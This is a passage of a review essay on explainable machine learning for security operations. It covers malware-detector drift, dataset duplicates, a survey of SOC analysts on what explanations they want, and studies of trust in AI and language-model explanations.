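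Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE only on images, so their experiments don't support its use on security data. People interpret FACE's concepts by looking at image patches, and it isn't obvious what they would look at for a list of app permissions, although a neural malware detector can in principle also be split into an encoder and a head. FACE explains a whole class rather than a single input, but an analyst investigating an alert needs an explanation of that alert. It works only on convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition, and the group has not yet tested whether people understand its concepts better than those of other methods.

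### Detectors that go out of date

Both methods start with an existing model. In its malware research, the group studies whether the model itself works well. One reason it may not is concept drift. Malware authors change their programs and Android itself changes, so a detector trained on older apps gradually misses more new malware. Retraining helps, but experts have to label the new apps.

Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024), in *MORPH*, tried to reduce that work by training the detector on its own labels for new apps. This risks reinforcing the detector's mistakes, so MORPH is stricter about accepting "harmless" labels than "malware" labels. Drift mostly makes detectors mistake malware for harmless software, so low-confidence "harmless" labels are often wrong, while "malware" labels are usually right even when confidence is low. Each month, MORPH randomly selects apps from those it labels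 as malware with at least 60% confidence, and adds an equal number of the apps it is most certain are harmless. It then retrains on a mixture of these and the original, expert-labeled data.

On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, MORPH raised the F1 score by 4.07% and cut the rate of missed malware by 14.78% compared with the same network left unchanged. On Windows programs, the improvements were 0.83% and 5.74%. MORPH could also replace every second round of expert labeling with little loss. On the Android data it reached an F1 score of 53.8%, against 23.3% for DroidEvolver++, an earlier self-updating detector. Most of that gap comes from using a neural network instead of linear models, since the unchanged network already scored far higher than DroidEvolver++.

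An F1 score of 53.8% is still poor. Alam and colleagues say that full automation isn't always possible, because if a new malware family looks nothing like the old ones, the detector labels all of it harmless and never learns to detect it. The dblp bibliography's page *Nidhi Rastogi* listed MORPH only as a preprint in May 2025. The group's next paper on drift mainly checked the data and methods that such studies use, rather than extending MORPH.

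### Duplicates, tuning and luck

In *R+R*, Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024) re-examined two Android datasets, Drebin and APIGraph. The Drebin data are the same 2019–2021 collection that MORPH used. About half of the training apps in each dataset were duplicates, with features identical to another app's. The proportion was much higher in some test months, such as January 2021, when 348 of the 385 malicious apps in the Drebin data were copies of a single input.

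A detector either catches all 348 or misses all of them. The group trained the same neural network five times, changing only the random numbers it started from. For that month, two of the networks had F1 scores of about 94% and the other three scored between 21% and 25%, so a researcher who trained only one network could have reported a score in either range.

The group then gave six models the same tuning budget and compared them on data with and without duplicates. The table shows their F1 scores on the Drebin data, in percent. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The contrastive networks are neural networks trained to place similar apps close together. The last column shows the scores when experts labeled 50 new apps a month. For that test, the group removed duplicates only within each month, so the scores aren't strictly comparable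 with the others.

| Model | Trained once, with duplicates | Trained once, without | Retrained monthly, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 74.7 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hierarchical contrastive network | 68.4 | 56.7 | 73.5 |
| Plain neural network | 66.2 | 53.6 | 67.9 |
| XGBoost | 63.7 | 59.5 | 82.2 |
| Support vector machine | 63.6 | 46.6 | 64.4 |
| Random forest | 46.7 | 41.5 | 61.9 |

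The contrastive network beat XGBoost by 11 points when the data included duplicates. Without them, XGBoost won by 2 points, and with monthly retraining it was almost 9 points ahead of every other model. An earlier study had rated XGBoost lower, partly because it tried at most 100 rounds of tree-building, while the group found that up to 400 helped. Alam and colleagues' claim that XGBoost consistently outperforms neural networks holds only in the tests without duplicates, since all three neural networks in the table beat it when duplicates were included. On the APIGraph data without duplicates, a support vector machine trained once scored slightly higher than XGBoost, 69.7% to 69.0%.

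Stale data were as harmful as duplicates. When the group left out apps from the six months just before the test period, XGBoost's score on the deduplicated Drebin data fell from 59.5% to 47.3%.

These results also cast doubt on MORPH's Android gain. When the group reran another team's published detector on the Drebin data with five random starting points, the best and worst average F1 scores differed by 10.6 points, more than twice MORPH's improvement of 4.07%. MORPH may well help, but showing that would take repeated runs on data without duplicates.

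Other researchers have found similar problems. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) concluded that duplicates make detectors look better than they are. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences in performance between two Android datasets that cover the same period. Muzaffar (2023), in *Investigating Feature and Model Importance in Android Malware Detection*, is more optimistic about features that can be read without running the app. He reports accuracies of up to 96.8% with them, but he also notes that many earlier studies used small and outdated datasets.

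Attackers can evade even a detector trained on clean, recent data. Bhusal and Rastogi surveyed attacks on Android malware classifiers, and defenses against them, in *Adversarial Patterns* (2022), which ACM Computing Surveys published in 2025. Alam and colleagues tested attacks that could add up to five features to a malicious app but not remove any. These small changes often got malware past every model tested. XGBoost, the most accurate model, was easier to fool than a plain neural network on the Drebin data when the attacker could add three or more features. As in PASA's intrusion test, the attack changed the features and not a working app, so real attackers might find evasion harder.

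### A faithful explanation of a bad detector

Duplicates also change what a detector learns. Alam and colleagues trained XGBoost on the Drebin data with and without duplicates, then compared the 50 features that mattered most to the model trained without them. The two models weighted these features very differently. Even faithful explanations of the two models would therefore give an analyst different accounts of what makes an app suspicious.

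Drift can also change which features matter to a model. The group used SHAP to track feature importance from July 2013 to June 2014 in models it retrained every month. In XGBoost, features for reading the device's identity and sending text messages stayed important throughout. An app's use of the permission to read the phone's state mattered less by June 2014, while its request for that permission mattered more. Feature importance changed less in the neural networks. The analysis covered only malware the models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show why they missed the rest. *LAMDA* (2025), another team's benchmark of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, also uses SHAP to trace such shifts.

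The group doesn't discuss in its papers what this means for explanations, but it seems safe to infer that a faithful explanation of a detector trained on stale or duplicated data accurately describes a model that nobody should rely on. For the three networks that did badly in January 2021, a faithful explanation would correctly show why each one classified 348 malicious apps as harmless, but not that a different random start might have reversed the result. Duplicates would also distort tests of explanation methods, because averaging faithfulness over that month's malware would mostly mean measuring one explanation 348 times.

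The group's PASA and FACE methods do not work as published on XGBoost, the model that did best with monthly retraining, because PASA needs gradients and FACE needs a neural network's internal activations. To explain XGBoost, Alam and colleagues used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP designed for decision trees.

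## What security analysts want from explanations, 2025

In *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues asked SOC staff what they want from an explanation. They asked a much larger group than the four experts who judged explanations for the group's 2023 study. The analysts mainly wanted to know what to do next and how an alert fitted into events in their own organization. They cared less about feature scores like those SHAP and LIME produce.

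### The survey and the interviews

The study lasted three months. In the first round, 248 people answered an online survey about their work, their tools and two mock dashboards shown as screenshots. In the second, the researchers interviewed 24 people by video. Nine were Tier 1 analysts, who sort incoming alerts; 11 were Tier 2 analysts, who investigate incidents; and four were Tier 3 analysts, who hunt for hidden threats. They had one to seven years' experience and worked on four continents. Some also judged sample explanations that an OpenAI model had written for realistic alerts.

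Rastogi and colleagues recruited participants through forums, professional networks and referrals from other participants, and acknowledge that referrals favor well-connected people. A more important limitation is that no one had to decide about a live alert, so the survey and interviews record what analysts say they would do. The findings also rest on interview quotations and give no percentages from the survey, so it is hard to tell how many of the 248 share a view that one or two people expressed.

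The first version appeared in March 2025 as *Survey Perspective*, with a partly different list of co-authors. It reported an industry survey in which analysts were highly interested in attack attribution, confidence scores and feature contributions. The July revision relies mainly on the interviews and ranks feature contributions much lower. The manuscript gives its venue as the October 2025 ACM CCS conference, but its DOI is a placeholder and dblp's list of the proceedings, *32nd CCS 2025* (2025), does not include it, so the paper is best treated as a preprint.

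### Next steps and context before feature scores

The first things analysts wanted were a short summary of the incident, signs of an attack such as a known malicious address, and a recommended action. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". But they valued a brief reason for the alert, such as that an email came from a domain known to be malicious.

The reason also had to make sense in the analyst's own organization. A SOC manager wanted to know where a confidence percentage came from before relying on it. Another participant complained that a popular detection platform lacked "the organizational perspective", which Rastogi and colleagues take to mean facts such as the value of the affected machine and its user's role.

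The paper illustrates the difference with a failed login under the username "admin". In this example, current tools show the analyst the log line that raised the alarm. The explanation Rastogi and colleagues prefer adds that the same address has tried to log in to other machines, that this machine has no user called "admin", and that the attempts match a known password-guessing campaign.

An analyst could act on that explanation, but it no longer explains the model in the sense used in the 2023 study. The added facts come from company records and outside intelligence, and they could all be true even if the detector had raised the alarm for some other reason. Tests of faithfulness therefore aren't enough to evaluate the explanation. Someone has to check whether its facts are right, and whether the analyst understands that they support the alert but don't show how the detector works.

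Analysts also wanted explanations to connect related alerts. When several severe alerts arrive, analysts have to work out whether they belong to a single attack, and current tools rarely help. Interviewees were interested in timelines that would, for example, link a phishing email to a later attempt to gain administrator rights.

The right amount of detail depended on the reader. Several participants with at least three years' experience had little use for step-by-step instructions but thought newcomers would benefit from them. Participants rarely mentioned using feature-contribution graphs or model-uncertainty fields during triage, but some found feature scores useful in slower work. One said they made risk easier to communicate, and another had used SHAP values to test how robust a model was.

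### Explanation friction and the trust curve

Rastogi and colleagues use the term "explanation friction" for when an explanation slows an analyst's work because it is too long or lacks necessary context. The same explanation can cause friction at one stage and help at another. A full ranking of features slows triage, but a Tier 3 analyst may need it when reviewing the incident afterwards.

The sixth finding concerns trust. The paper's trust–explainability curve plots trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, against the complexity of the explanation. Trust is low when the tool gives no reason for an alert, peaks at moderate detail, and falls when there is too much detail.

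The curve is a conceptual sketch, as the paper says. The researchers coded interview remarks by the trust and level of detail they seemed to express, turned the codes into scores, and plotted the averages. For example, they rated the remark "I'd trust the system if it summarizes the threat quickly" as high trust at moderate complexity and low trust at extreme detail, although the analyst did not mention extreme detail. They did not test whether changing the length of an explanation changed analysts' decisions.

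An appendix gives 20 of the scored remarks, two from each of ten analysts, on a scale of 10 instead of 5. The average trust score rises with complexity, from 4.75 for low to 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. The published scores don't show the decline, though it may be in the data the paper omits for lack of space. The coding also mixes detail with usefulness. One of the highest scores for a complex explanation, a 9, went to a remark praising "immediate action steps", which are among the simplest things a dashboard can show.

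The evidence for a decline in trust is that some interviewees said long or obscure justifications might make them question the tool or ignore the explanation. The curve does not separate these two reactions, although an analyst in a hurry may skip an explanation without trusting the tool any less.

### One phishing alert in CORTEX

Rastogi and colleagues propose a framework called CORTEX to reduce friction. (The system in *CORTEX* (2025), in which language-model agents triage alerts together, is unrelated.) The framework shows a brief explanation first and lets the analyst open more, a principle known as progressive disclosure. Two of its four modules adjust the amount of detail. One does so according to the alert's severity, the analyst's preferences and the point at which more detail would cause friction. The other, the Feedback and Learning Module, tracks which panels analysts open and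 changes the default view for each person or role.

In the paper's example, someone sends the finance department an email with a suspicious attachment. A Tier 1 analyst sees the label "Spearphishing" (phishing aimed at particular people) and a threat score of 91 out of 100. The summary says that the sender's domain is known to be malicious and recommends isolating the device.

The Tier 2 view adds a timeline. The email arrived at 08:32, the recipient opened it at 08:34, and a macro, a small program inside the attachment, ran at 08:35. The device belongs to the head of the finance team. The view also shows that the wording resembled earlier phishing emails and that the login sequence was unusual.

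The Tier 3 view adds feature attributions and the matching entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. It also identifies the detector as an XGBoost-based model trained on phishing emails from 2023.

This example shows a drawback of short explanations. A detector trained on 2023 emails may be out of date, which affects how far anyone should trust the score of 91. Only the Tier 3 view gives the age of the training data, but the Tier 1 analyst must act immediately. The attributions of 92% confidence to the sender's domain and 86% to the attachment can't be shares of one total, and their meaning is not explained in the example.

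### The reported gains

The paper reports results for CORTEX in a box in its discussion section. Analysts triaged ten alerts in a simulated SOC, using an interface with either basic explanations or CORTEX's tiered ones. With CORTEX, average triage time was 3.3 minutes instead of 4.1, about 20% less. Cognitive load was 18% lower on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire for rating how demanding a task is. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% with the basic interface.

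These figures are weak evidence. The box doesn't give the number of participants, how the researchers assigned them to the interfaces, or any test of whether the differences could be due to chance. It quotes an analyst from a "pilot study", but the methods section describes only the survey and the interviews. The box also omits how often analysts reached the right verdict, so they could have saved time by agreeing with the detector too readily.

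An analyst's confidence can also match a model's confidence without matching its accuracy. Suppose a detector reports 95% confidence on each of 100 alerts but is right about only 70 of them. An analyst who is 95% sure of each verdict matches the model's confidence but trusts it far too much. The 82% figure does not measure trust calibration as Rastogi and colleagues define it, which is agreement between perceived and actual reliability.

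### Useful leads and misplaced trust

The analysts in the 2025 study were more tolerant of errors than Bhusal and colleagues, who had warned in 2023 that errors in security explanations are dangerous. The analysts would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One welcomed extra information that was only 60% accurate, because it would still save time about 60% of the time and the team would learn from experience when it was wrong.

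Whether it is sensible to tolerate inaccurate explanations depends on how quickly an analyst can catch the errors. Suppose a correct lead saves five minutes and a wrong one causes a ten-minute detour. At 60% accuracy, the analyst loses an average of one minute per alert (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1). If a quick lookup exposes a wrong lead after one minute, the analyst instead saves an average of 2.6 minutes (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6). Tolerating errors is therefore reasonable for leads that analysts check, but dangerous when they close an alert because of an explanation, since an error can then mean a missed attack.

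Experience may not teach analysts to recognize that kind of error. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Analysts soon find out when they have followed a false lead, but they may never learn that they wrongly closed one of those rare alerts.

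An example in the paper shows how an explanation can be convincing but partly wrong. Three log entries record a failed login, a switch to the administrator account and an outbound connection. The narrative that CORTEX would produce begins with "initial brute-force access", but a single failed login is neither brute force nor access. The narrative then matches the sequence to an ATT&CK technique for the Windows command shell, although the commands in the log belong to Unix-like systems. An analyst would be right to investigate these events, but could easily accept the brute-force access as fact.

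Rastogi and colleagues want to replace misplaced trust with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. CORTEX is meant to give analysts just enough reasoning to keep them from underestimating the system's reliability or overestimating its certainty. The researchers also recommend letting analysts challenge explanations and attaching a record of the model version, settings and training data to each explanation.

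These are good aims, but the trust–explainability curve is a poor guide to them. Its peak marks the level of detail at which analysts trust the tool most, whether or not it is reliable. For an unreliable detector, an explanation at the peak would do the most harm. To calibrate trust, a designer would have to plot the gap between trust and accuracy instead.

### Experiments with explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes experiments outside security in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and relied on it more. When the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If the same is true of security analysts, asking them which explanations they trust is a bad way to choose one.

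Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions as well as opinions. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four explanation styles. The styles were a confidence bar, a written rationale of two or three sentences, a counterfactual, and a hybrid that showed a confidence bar and let the user open a written rationale. The counterfactual described what would have changed the verdict, such as the source address not being on a threat list.

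| Measure | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid style resembles CORTEX's progressive disclosure, so its good result gives that design some support. However, its lead over counterfactuals in accuracy was not statistically significant, and it was more demanding than a confidence bar alone. Participants read written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The score Rajhans calls "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a higher score need not mean better-placed trust. Rajhans acknowledges that the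 sample was small. Every participant always had some form of explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none.

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, tested AI explanations with 139 people who had to decide whether to block possibly malicious internet domains. The explanations did not improve performance or increase trust, and participants with security knowledge trusted the AI less after using them. These participants seem to have applied their own criteria, and seeing where the AI set the boundary between malicious and harmless domains may have made them doubt its verdicts more. Lower trust would be welcome if people had trusted the AI too much, but in that case their decisions should also have improved, and they did not.

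The two experiments are compatible, since one style of explanation can outperform another even if neither is better than no explanation. Roch's study is larger and addresses the more basic question of whether explanations help at all. It is evidence against the idea that a clear reason alone makes analysts more confident or accurate, at least for this task.

Evidence from working SOCs is scarcer. Ndichu and colleagues classified 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had field evidence. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites one study in which analysts made little use of a deployed explanation tool and were no more accurate with it. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations shifted analysts' mental effort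 from the alert to the explanation without eliminating it. That is a reason to be cautious about CORTEX's 18% reduction in cognitive load.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce the kind of explanation the 2025 interviewees asked for, with a readable story and a recommended action. But in *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security staff gave language-model explanations average usefulness ratings of only 3.00 to 3.10 out of 5 across three scenarios that involved writing rules for network-intrusion detectors. The paper calls these ratings moderately positive, but they are about the middle of the scale.

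The explanations' accuracy looks better. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared model-written explanations with descriptions of what the attackers had done. Average scores across the tasks ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. Another language model did the scoring, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. But the test covered only attacks the models had correctly identified, so it doesn't show how persuasive their explanations are when they misclassify harmless activity as an attack.

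Analysts seem to get the most from language models when the analysts stay in charge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a ten-month study of 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts, who mainly used the models to interpret data and improve their writing while making decisions themselves. It also cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that test, summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, but analysts working with a model could produce more readable summaries with less effort.

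The SOC practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations (false statements by the models). Most wanted a human in the loop, and a minority would let a model decide alone. They were particularly worried about attacks that a trusted model might miss. One participant proposed tuning models to err on the side of false alarms, which should reduce missed attacks but would give analysts more alerts to review.
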